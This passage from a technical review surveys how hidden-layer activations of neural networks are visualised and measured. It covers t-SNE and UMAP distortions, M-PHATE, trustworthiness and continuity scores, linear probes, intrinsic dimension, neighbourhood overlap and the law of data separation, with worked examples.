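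The grouping is a weak point. At the last layer of both networks, some groups contained several different digits even though the network's predictions for them were correct. As a check, Halnaut and colleagues tested the digit network on clothing images, where its accuracy was 5.6%. The diagram had 99 groups, compared with 37 for digits, so it at least looks very different when the network fails.

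Comparing every pair of examples is slow. It took 66 minutes for the small network on a cluster of 51 computers, and 26 hours for VGG16. Like the Grand Tour, the method doesn't support branching networks, and it runs out of distinguishable colours if there are many classes.

### Following units instead of examples

Some similar-looking pictures follow hidden units through training instead of data points through layers. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, in which each point is a hidden unit at one moment in training. The paper's MNIST network has three hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 300 epochs, so the picture contains $192 \times 300 = 57{,}600$ points. Each unit's position depends on its activations for a sample of the images, so units from all layers can be plotted in the same space, whatever the width of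 the layers.

The method rescales each unit's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1 at every epoch, and then connects the points in a graph. If $\tau$ and $\upsilon$ are epochs and $i$ and $j$ are units, the strength of a connection is

$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big) = \begin{cases} \text{similarity of units } i \text{ and } j \text{ at epoch } \tau & \text{if } \tau = \upsilon \\ \text{similarity of unit } i \text{ to itself at } \tau \text{ and } \upsilon & \text{if } i = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

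Unit 3 at epoch 10 is therefore connected to all other units at epoch 10 and to itself at other epochs, but not to unit 8 at epoch 11. The projection method PHATE simulates random walks on this graph and places points close together if walks from them tend to reach the same places. The graph itself aligns the epochs, because it links each unit to itself at earlier and later epochs.

In the MNIST picture, units took large steps in the early epochs and smaller ones later, and units that responded to the same digit gradually came together. Gigante and colleagues also measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours remained neighbours after the projection. The share was 95% among the same unit's positions at other epochs, about as good as ordinary t-SNE, but only 26% among other units at the same epoch. Although 26% was the best result of the methods they compared, it means that two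 units side by side in the picture are often not close neighbours in the data.

M-PHATE is most useful for seeing what happens to a network when its task changes. Gigante and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 400 units on a series of digit tasks. In networks that forgot earlier tasks, the arrangement of units tended to collapse suddenly at each switch. Networks that were also trained on a few examples from earlier tasks performed best and mostly kept their arrangement. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) adapts the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

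## How far a two-dimensional picture can be trusted

Gigante and colleagues compared their M-PHATE picture with the data and found that it kept only 26% of a unit's neighbours at the same epoch. A reader who has only the picture can't make that comparison. Three clusters, a wide gap or a lone point in a plot of a hidden layer may be in the activations, or may come from the method used to draw the plot.

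Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if a dataset consists of round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them in the plot. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) examine the harder converse question of what clusters in the plot prove about the data.

### One picture, many datasets

They measure how clustered a dataset is with the silhouette score. For a point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Then

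$$S(i) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart, and close to 0 if most points are hardly nearer to their own cluster than to the next one.

Bergam and colleagues' central theorem is that, for any dataset whose clusters have at least two points each and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score only $\epsilon$ times as high. A possible plot is an arrangement where the gradient is zero, so the algorithm can stop there. A plot with perfectly tight clusters can therefore come from data with a score of 0.9, 0.1 or 0.001.

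To build an impostor, we add the same constant $C$ to all squared distances. We can do this by giving each point its own new coordinate, set to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all others. The squared distance between any two points then grows by $C/2 + C/2 = C$. In t-SNE's formula for $p_{j|i}$, this multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so the factor cancels.

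The earlier t-SNE example had a point with three others at distances 1, 1 and 3. If the first two belong to the point's own cluster and the third to another, its silhouette score is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1, 1 and 9 into 101, 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05, 10.05 and 10.44 and the score falls to 0.04. With $\sigma_i = 1$, the t-SNE probabilities remain 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009.

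Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor of a real dataset of gene measurements for 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's clusters were much weaker than the original's, but the two t-SNE plots were practically indistinguishable.

The impostor keeps some of the original's structure. Adding a constant doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The construction with extra coordinates also keeps the original coordinates, so any flat boundary that separated two classes before still separates them. The impostor may therefore be as good as the original for judging whether the output layer can separate the classes. The theorem implies that a reader can't tell from the plot how strong the separation is.

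The same property also makes t-SNE unstable. If you add a huge constant to all the squared distances in a dataset and then scale them down, the distances become almost equal but the t-SNE plot doesn't change. Every plot that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from a dataset in which all points are almost equally far apart, and tiny changes to such a dataset can turn one plot into any other. In a demonstration with 200 points, Bergam and colleagues got very different plots from datasets whose squared distances differed by no more than 1%.

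Similarly, adding the same amount to all distances (rather than to their squares) leaves UMAP's graph unchanged, because UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour before it computes any weights. In the experiments, UMAP's plot of the impostor cells looked much like its plot of the real ones, except that the clusters were in different positions.

In a wide hidden layer, noise can have the same effect as the extra coordinates. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so independent noise in many units adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE plot stayed much the same. One can see this as exaggeration or as useful noise filtering, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge earlier work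 that takes the second view.

### Hubs and outliers

A single added point can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In a standard Gaussian cloud with 2,000 dimensions, two random points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset, and t-SNE assigned it much of the probability that had held the clusters together. The same point barely changed the PCA plot. It affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several such points considerably changed the shape of UMAP's clusters.

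The opposite problem occurs with outliers, which t-SNE hides. However far a point is from all others, its probabilities $p_{j|i}$ must add up to 1, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest of the plot can't be more than about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 units, if the rest is narrower than 1). In practice, they rarely saw a gap of more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them together.

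The test most similar to plotting a hidden layer used the language model RoBERTa to turn each of 2,225 BBC news articles into 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 disruptive points could halve the silhouette score of the five topics in the plot. Adding 1,100 outliers left the topics intact, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the existing clusters. t-SNE is therefore unreliable for finding inputs that a network treats as unusual.

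### Neighbours that don't fit in a plane

These failures concern t-SNE and, to some extent, UMAP. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask whether any method could do better. They describe the data as a graph that links neighbouring points. A picture preserves the graph if there is some distance $r$ such that

$$\text{neighbours are closer than } r, \qquad \text{all other pairs are at least } \alpha r \text{ apart.}$$

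With $\alpha = 1$, we can recover the graph by linking every pair of points closer than $r$. With a smaller $\alpha$, some non-neighbours may be closer together than some neighbours. The distances between non-neighbours are otherwise unrestricted, so this condition is much weaker than requiring an accurate map.

This condition can still be impossible to meet in a plane. Suppose a point has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. With $\alpha = 1$, all six must be within $r$ of the centre and at least $r$ from one another. Any two must then be separated by an angle of more than 60° at the centre, which leaves room for at most five.

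The general argument also depends on how many points fit in the available space. Suppose that each of 10,000 points has 16 neighbours, and that any point can reach any other in at most five steps, which is typical if the links are random. If neighbours are drawn at most $r$ apart, all the points lie in a disc of radius $5r$. At most $(5.5/0.5)^2 = 121$ points can be at least $r$ apart, because the discs of radius $r/2$ around them can't overlap and must fit in a disc of radius $5.5r$. But at least $10{,}000/17 \approx 588$ points can be chosen so that no two are neighbours, because each choice rules out only that point and its 16 neighbours. Some of these non-neighbours must therefore be drawn less than $r$ apart. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the limit only to 441.

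Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all graphs with $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even if the space can be curved and some overlap is allowed. In ordinary flat space with $\alpha = 1$, almost all graphs need at least about $n/15$ dimensions, which is about 133 for 2,000 points. Clear clusters generally don't remove the problem. These results don't contradict the guarantees for t-SNE, because a plot can show the right clusters and still scramble the neighbours inside them.

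"Almost all" refers to all possible graphs, and most of these look nothing like real data. In a randomly chosen graph, each pair of points is linked with probability one half, so in a graph of 2,000 points each point has about 1,000 neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues obtain a slightly weaker result for graphs with few links per point, but those links are also random.

The activations in a hidden layer may have a low intrinsic dimension, filling only a few independent directions even if the layer has hundreds of units. A flat sheet of 10,000 points fits in a plane, and crossing it from corner to opposite corner takes dozens of steps. Snoeck and colleagues leave such data as an open question. A low intrinsic dimension also limits the impostors, because many points can't all be nearly equally far apart in a few dimensions.

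But even low-dimensional data may not fit accurately in a two-dimensional plot. In three dimensions, a point can have 12 neighbours that aren't neighbours of each other, while in the plane it can have only five. Even the surface of a sphere, which has two dimensions, can't lie flat without tearing or overlapping. Both theorems are therefore good reasons to check a plot of a hidden layer, but neither shows that a particular plot is wrong.

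### The elephant

Biologists have long argued about such plots. In single-cell genomics, the data are a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Researchers routinely plot the rows with t-SNE or UMAP, usually after reducing them to a few dozen dimensions with PCA. Chari and Pachter (2023) compared these plots with the original tables in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*.

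They found each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the table and in the plot, and measured the mismatch between the two lists with the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, and at 0.7 the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Some of this loss already happened in the PCA step. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance in a group of cells grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

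In another test, they merged two collections of pancreas cells with two different methods and measured how well each method had mixed the cells. The methods did about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to have mixed the collections thoroughly and the other hardly at all. Comparing two layers or two networks by looking at their plots could mislead in the same way.

A two-dimensional plot may distort even data that could be laid flat. Chari and Pachter ran UMAP on a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. None of the plots recovered the sheet, and some settings broke it into separate islands. In a plot of a machine-learning dataset, they also found that clusters that appeared to contain a single digit had other digits mixed in. Such errors are easy to miss, because points drawn later can cover earlier ones.

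Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses a plot in the shape of an elephant. They trained a network to arrange cells in any chosen outline while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, on two measures. They concluded that such plots are arbitrary and counter-productive for exploring data.

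Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both scores are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve, so they added measures based on neighbours and classes. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, more than 90% of a cell's neighbours had the same type as the cell, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. t-SNE and UMAP always kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, but never as much as 40%, while the elephant and PCA kept less than 5%.

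The cell types came from clustering the same data, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells whose true classes they knew, and only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes. This is strong evidence against the elephant argument, which is the only part of the critique that Lause and colleagues address.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that the plots lose most of a point's exact neighbours, and both advise against calculating anything from positions in the plot. Lause and colleagues recommend the plots only for forming hypotheses, as do de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and UMAP's co-inventor McInnes.

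They do disagree about how to interpret the gaps. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They take this to mean that distances between thousands of gene measurements are a poor guide to cell types, and that preserving those distances may be undesirable. But we would also expect higher scores if the methods exaggerate clusters. In the simulation the classes were real, so exaggerating them helped the reader. With a hidden layer, the analyst often doesn't know whether the groups are real and can't tell from the plot.

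The positions of the clusters are even less reliable than the gaps. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) sampled ten clusters equally far apart in ten dimensions. The t-SNE plot placed some in a ring around others, so some pairs looked close and others distant. They mention that starting t-SNE from a PCA plot may reduce such distortions. They also warn that t-SNE can form false clusters in weakly clustered data if its early phase, which pulls points into tight groups, runs too long.

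The size of a cluster also means little, because t-SNE uses a narrower Gaussian curve in dense regions than in sparse ones, which evens out their densities. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density among the known faults of such methods, along with exaggerated differences between clusters and paths that don't exist in the data. The paper presents software that shows distortion on the plot itself.

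### A thousand runs of the same method

Running a method several times seems an obvious way to find out which patterns are real. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) tested this in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* by running UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times for each of the smaller ones. They used Procrustes analysis to align each plot with the first, then measured the remaining difference.

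The amount of variation differed greatly between datasets. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could disagree about how many groups there are. Nylund and colleagues suggest plotting each point's median position over many runs, which recovered the original clusters in this case.

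A three-dimensional Gaussian cloud has no clusters, yet UMAP plots of it showed denser and sparser patches. These patches hardly changed over 1,000 runs, so someone who repeated the plot because they had read that UMAP varies would have concluded that the patches were real.

This is probably because all the runs used the same points. Any random sample is by chance a little denser in some places than in others, and UMAP builds these variations into its graph every time, so repeating the run tests only the algorithm's own randomness. Nylund and colleagues therefore changed the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the spurious patches without much harm to the plots' average quality scores. Larger changes tended to damage local detail.

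With a hidden layer, an even better option is often to run new inputs through the network and plot the resulting activations. A cluster that reappears isn't an accident of the first sample, although the projection method may still exaggerate it.

### Checking a plot against the layer

Two standard measures compare each point's neighbours in the plot with its neighbours in the layer. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close in the plot but not in the layer. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are close in the layer but not in the plot. For $n$ points and $k$ neighbours (with $k$ less than half of $n$), the formulas are

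$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in \text{false}_k(i)} \big(r_{ij} - k\big)$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in \text{missing}_k(i)} \big(\hat r_{ij} - k\big)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the layer (1 for the nearest), and $\hat r_{ij}$ is its rank in the plot. A false neighbour therefore incurs a larger penalty if it was far away in the layer. Both measures are 1 if the plot contains no errors, and a random arrangement scores about 0.5 when $k$ is small compared with $n$.

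As a small example, suppose five inputs A, B, C, D and E lie along one direction of a layer, at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. A plot leaves the first four where they are but draws the outlier E at −0.5, right beside A. For $k = 1$:

| Input | Nearest in the layer | Nearest in the plot | Penalty for the false neighbour | Penalty for the missing neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | E | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
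| B | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| C | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| D | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| E | D | A | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The factor in front of the sums is $2/(5 \cdot 1 \cdot 6) = 1/15$. Trustworthiness is $1 - 6/15 = 0.6$, and continuity is $1 - 4/15 \approx 0.73$.

In a larger dataset, the same mistake would go unnoticed. If two of 2,000 points have the worst possible false neighbour and all others are correct, trustworthiness is still 0.999. So it makes sense to colour each point by its own penalty as well as reporting the average.

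Neither measure can detect an impostor, because both use only the order of the distances, and adding a constant to every distance doesn't change that order. The plot therefore gets the same score whether the clusters in the layer are strong or very weak. Changing the perplexity doesn't help, because the theorem holds for every perplexity. The analyst has to use the sizes of the distances, for example by comparing the silhouette score in the layer with the score in the plot.

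A plot can also fail to show a structure that the analyst expects. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, look for the cause by examining the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it draws anything. A point's precision is the share of its links, by weight, that lead to points with the same class label:

$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{\sum_{\text{neighbours } j \text{ with the same label}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all neighbours } j} w_{ij}}$$

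A point's recall is the share of the other points with its label that it links to. Suppose a handwritten 3 has links of weight 0.2 to each of four other 3s and a link of weight 0.4 to a 5. Its precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to other 3s, which is $0.8/1.2 = 0.67$. This is lower than the four-fifths of its neighbours that are 3s, because the link to the 5 has twice the weight of each of the others. If the sample contains 200 images of 3s, its recall is $4/199$, or 2%.

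If precision is low, the classes are already mixed in the graph, because of either the layer itself or the number of neighbours, and we can't expect any drawing of the graph to separate them. If precision and recall are high but the plot still mixes the classes, the drawing step caused the mixing. More neighbours usually raise recall and lower precision, so comparing the two helps in choosing the perplexity. Van der Hoorn and colleagues point out that trustworthiness and continuity also depend on a choice of $k$, and that it isn't clear whether this should match the perplexity. Their own measures need labels, so they wouldn't have revealed the light and dark digits that Rauber and colleagues discovered.

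Varying the perplexity can still reveal other faults. Chari and Pachter plotted the same mouse embryo cells with 5 and with 50 neighbours, and whole groups of cells that seemed to exist under only one condition appeared or vanished depending on that number. A pattern that depends on such a choice needs other evidence. Comparing the plot with one of an untrained network tests instead whether training produced the pattern.

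### Do viewers draw the right conclusions?

A plot can pass all these checks and still mislead people. There is very little evidence about how well people read plots of hidden layers. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to plot what a network has learned, usually on the assumption that a better network produces better-separated clusters. The paper tests this assumption with plots of MNIST networks over the course of training. Three of the networks were over 90% accurate, and one was only about 70% accurate. Colleagues who saw the plots picked out the bad network about half the time.

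Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so the plots did carry some information. But an accuracy gap of 20 percentage points is large, and counting errors would have revealed it. This was an informal test in one department with a single set of plots, so the 50% is only a rough estimate.

More formal studies have addressed other questions. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) studied how people see clusters in plots of general datasets, not of hidden layers. In a preliminary round, 20 computer science students who knew the number and sizes of the classes chose the best of five versions of each plot. This is a reasonable way to find good settings for an experiment, but an analyst who similarly adjusts the perplexity until the expected classes appear can't count the resulting plot as evidence for those classes.

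Studies of visualisation tools often measure whether people like using them. *t-viSNE* (2020) compared a tool for examining t-SNE plots with Google's Embedding Projector, and reported how long tasks took and how helpful participants found each tool. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) asked 31 graduate students to try seven tools that explain neural networks, for five to seven minutes each. Their own tool, which animates the training of a small network, scored 80.97 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, ahead of TensorFlow Playground at 77.82. Over 70% of the participants said the visualisations had made training seem substantially more transparent.

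The students explored freely and weren't asked questions about the networks, so the study didn't test whether they understood them correctly. They rated their trust in each tool, including their confidence in the accuracy of its results, and NeuroViz received the highest average, 4.20 out of 5. But a viewer could give the same rating to a convincing plot of clusters that don't exist. To test understanding, researchers would have to show people plots of layers whose structure is known, ask what they conclude, and count the correct answers.

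## Measuring the whole dataset without projecting it

Many faults of projected plots come from reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. An analyst can avoid this by computing a number from each layer's full table of activations and plotting it against depth. The curve doesn't depend on a projection method, though it leaves out the positions of individual examples. Each measurement also misses some properties of the data, and two reasonable measurements of similar networks can give quite different impressions.

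### Linear probes

A classifier's last step is a flat cut, so it makes sense to ask how well a flat cut would work at earlier layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, train a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations. They call it a probe. If $h_k$ is the list of activations at layer $k$, the probe computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

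Training the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network. The training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. The probe's error on new examples measures how far the classes are from being linearly separable in that layer. In Olah's one-dimensional dataset, the best probe on the input misclassifies 25% of the points, while a probe on the two hidden units misclassifies none.

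No layer can add information about the input, yet probes usually improve with depth. To explain this, Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of raw code for the same lion. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognise the lion in time to escape only from the picture. Similarly, a deep layer can hold less information than the input, but in a form that a linear classifier can use.

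Their test on ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, put a probe after each of 16 residual blocks:

| Position | Channels | Probe error on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error fell at almost every block, even though training only rewards separability at the output. Part of the fall comes from later probes having more inputs. Block 1 has about 200,000 activations per image, too many for a practical probe, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image into one number. The probe at the input therefore received three numbers per image, and the probe at block 16 received 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, where every block has 1,024 channels.

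Probe results, like plots, need an untrained network as a baseline. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, random weights alone reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%, and most of that reduction came from the first ReLU.

Probes can also find faults that don't show up in the network's accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately impractical 128-layer network and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

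A probe can have a high error even when the information is present. In the one-dimensional dataset, $x$ determines the class completely, but no single cut separates the classes. A probe with more activations than examples can also reach a low training error on almost any labels, so the error has to be measured on examples that the probe wasn't trained on.

### Intrinsic dimension

A layer's points may fill only a few independent directions, so its intrinsic dimension can be far below its number of units. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden layers with an estimator that Facco and colleagues published in 2017. The estimator needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

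Suppose the points have constant density out to the distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is $t^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions. So for the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$,

$$P(\mu \le t) = 1 - t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1$$

which is also the form in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). On a surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions this happens for only one point in 1,024. The dimension that makes the observed ratios most likely is

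$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

Four points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 would give an estimate of $4/1.376 \approx 2.9$. Real estimates use hundreds or thousands of points, and take only seconds even for 10,000 points with 100,000 activations each.

Ansuini and colleagues applied the estimator to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using about 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, and averaged the results over the categories. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 in the layers about 20% to 40% of the way through, then fell steadily, often to around ten at the output. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the dimension stayed nearly constant across layers, so training must have produced the rise and fall.

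PCA would not have shown this. In the last hidden layer of the trained VGG-16, covering 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, but the intrinsic dimension was about 18. The data therefore lie on a strongly curved surface. The number of components needed also changed in much the same way from layer to layer whether or not the network was trained.

The fall in dimension near the output appears to be connected with generalisation. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels, it memorised them perfectly, and the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. Among the 14 ImageNet classifiers, the dimension of the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and networks with lower values tended to have higher test accuracy (a correlation of magnitude 0.94). But the 14 networks belong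 to only three families and differ in many other ways, so a low dimension may accompany accuracy without causing it.

The small MNIST network didn't show the initial rise when trained on ordinary digits. Ansuini and colleagues then added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to 3, and the curve through the layers now rose and fell as in the large networks. They suggest that the early layers remove large variation that is irrelevant to the class, which uncovers the other directions of variation.

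The same experiment shows a weakness of the estimator. Random brightness adds a way for images to differ, so strictly the dimension should have gone up, but the estimate went down because the images were stretched so far in one direction that an image's nearest neighbours were mostly those of similar brightness. The estimate therefore describes the data at the scale of the distances between neighbours, and that scale changes with the size of the sample. Ansuini and colleagues checked for this by repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) instead uses neighbours further away, which gives steadier results when noise inflates the estimate at short distances.

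The estimator also tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20. The peaks of 100 to 120 are therefore lower bounds, but the finding that the dimension rises and falls still holds. A more basic limitation is that the estimator ignores class labels, so it gives the same intrinsic dimension whether two classes are thoroughly mixed on one sheet or lie on separate sheets.

These numbers also help with a question about projections that the impossibility theorems of Snoeck and colleagues left open, namely whether real layers are simple enough to fit in a plane. A layer with an intrinsic dimension of 12 isn't, and the middle layers are much worse. (*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies the same estimator to transformers.)

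### Neighbourhood overlap

Intrinsic dimension can stay constant while every point changes its neighbours. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked at the neighbours themselves. If $\mathcal{N}_k^l(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of example $i$ in layer $l$, the neighbourhood overlap of layers $l$ and $m$ is

$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big|\mathcal{N}_k^l(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^m(i)\big|}{k}$$

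If each example keeps 12 of its 30 neighbours from one layer to the next, the overlap is 0.4. Computing this doesn't require comparing coordinates between layers, so the layers can have different widths. Counting neighbours with the same label instead gives the neighbourhood hit of Rauber and colleagues, computed in the full layer rather than in a plot.

A second method finds clusters without using labels. It estimates how densely the points are packed around each example:

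$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\, r_{i,k}^{\,d}}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The method must use the intrinsic dimension because a layer can have 100,000 units, and raising a distance to that power would make the densities meaningless. An example with a higher density than all its neighbours marks a peak, and every other example joins the peak of its nearest neighbour with a higher density. The method merges two peaks if the dip in density between them is no deeper than chance would explain.

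Doimo studied ResNet-152 using 300 images from each of 300 ImageNet categories and $k = 30$. By layer 34, the network had removed the structure of the raw images and the data formed a single density peak. At layer 97 there were two peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. Most of the change in neighbours also occurred in a few layers near the output. The final peaks still reflected this sequence, because the regions connecting related classes were denser than those connecting unrelated ones.

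Not all networks show this late transition. In a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them with the architecture common in language models, Doimo found a more gradual change, with peaks already present in the middle layers. In iGPT, a network trained to complete images without labels, the peaks didn't match the ImageNet categories, but neighbours tended to share a class in the middle of the network, where the intrinsic dimension was low.

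The sudden transition in ResNet-152 seems to contradict the smooth improvement that Alain and Bengio measured with probes in ResNet-50. Both results can be right, because a probe can pick out one useful direction, while a distance adds up the differences in every direction. For example, a layer might have 10,000 units of pure noise, each with variance 1, and one more unit whose average differs by 4 between two classes. A probe that finds this unit classifies about 98% of the examples correctly. But the squared distance between two examples averages about 20,000 within a class and only 16 more between classes, so an example's neighbours come from both classes almost equally. Class information can therefore be easy to read with a probe long before it shapes the neighbourhoods enough to show up in neighbourhood overlap. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show how little of the layer's variation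 the class accounts for.

### The law of data separation

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, propose that every layer of a trained classifier contributes equally. They measure how poorly the classes are separated by

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\big(S_W S_B^{+}\big)$$

$S_W$ is the average covariance within the classes, $S_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions that it doesn't flatten. With a single unit, $D$ is just one variance divided by another. If class A has activations 0 and 2 and class B has 4 and 6, the variance within the classes is 1, the variance of the class means is 4, and $D$ is 0.25. The law is

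$$D_l = \rho^{\,l} D_0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

where $D_l$ is the value after $l$ layers. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten layers reduce $D$ by a factor of 1,024.

He and Su plotted the logarithm of $D$ against the layer number and got nearly straight lines for trained feedforward networks, across several training algorithms and depths. Networks with random weights didn't follow the law, which emerged during training. For residual networks, the natural unit is a whole block rather than a single layer.

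Experiments show this pattern, but nobody has proved it for realistic networks. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that the spread within classes shrinks at a geometric rate in deep linear networks. The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and that the weights are balanced across layers, as small as possible and approximately low-rank. Photographs aren't nearly perpendicular to one another, and practical networks aren't linear. The law can also hardly hold for some networks, such as the 128-layer network whose first half was unused.

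In principle, $D$ can fall at a constant rate while neighbourhoods change suddenly. If $D$ starts at 1,000 and halves at every layer, the classes stay badly mixed through most of the layers, and then $D$ drops from well above 1 to well below it within a few layers. A score limited to values between 0 and 1 would stay low and then jump. Computing $D$ and the neighbourhood overlap on the same network would show whether this explains the findings for ResNet-152.

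The measure relies on class means, so it can mislead when they coincide. In the one-dimensional dataset, class A lies in the middle and B on both sides, so both have a mean of 0. In a random sample the means will differ slightly. If they differ by 0.1 and the classes are equally common, $D$ is about 148, which correctly indicates poor separation. But if the sample is perfectly symmetric, $S_B$ and its pseudo-inverse are zero, and $D$ takes its best possible value of 0 even though no single cut can separate the classes. The measure works well after the hidden layer. B is still in two pieces there, but $D$ is below 0.001 because the pieces are spread out at right angles to the line between the class means.

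### Comparing whole layers

Neighbourhood overlap compares two layers using a few neighbours of each example. Another option is to use the distances between all pairs of examples. Swapping two units or rotating the whole layer doesn't change these distances, so in *Visualizing Representations* Olah describes a representation by its table of distances. For 1,000 examples, the table covers 499,500 different pairs.

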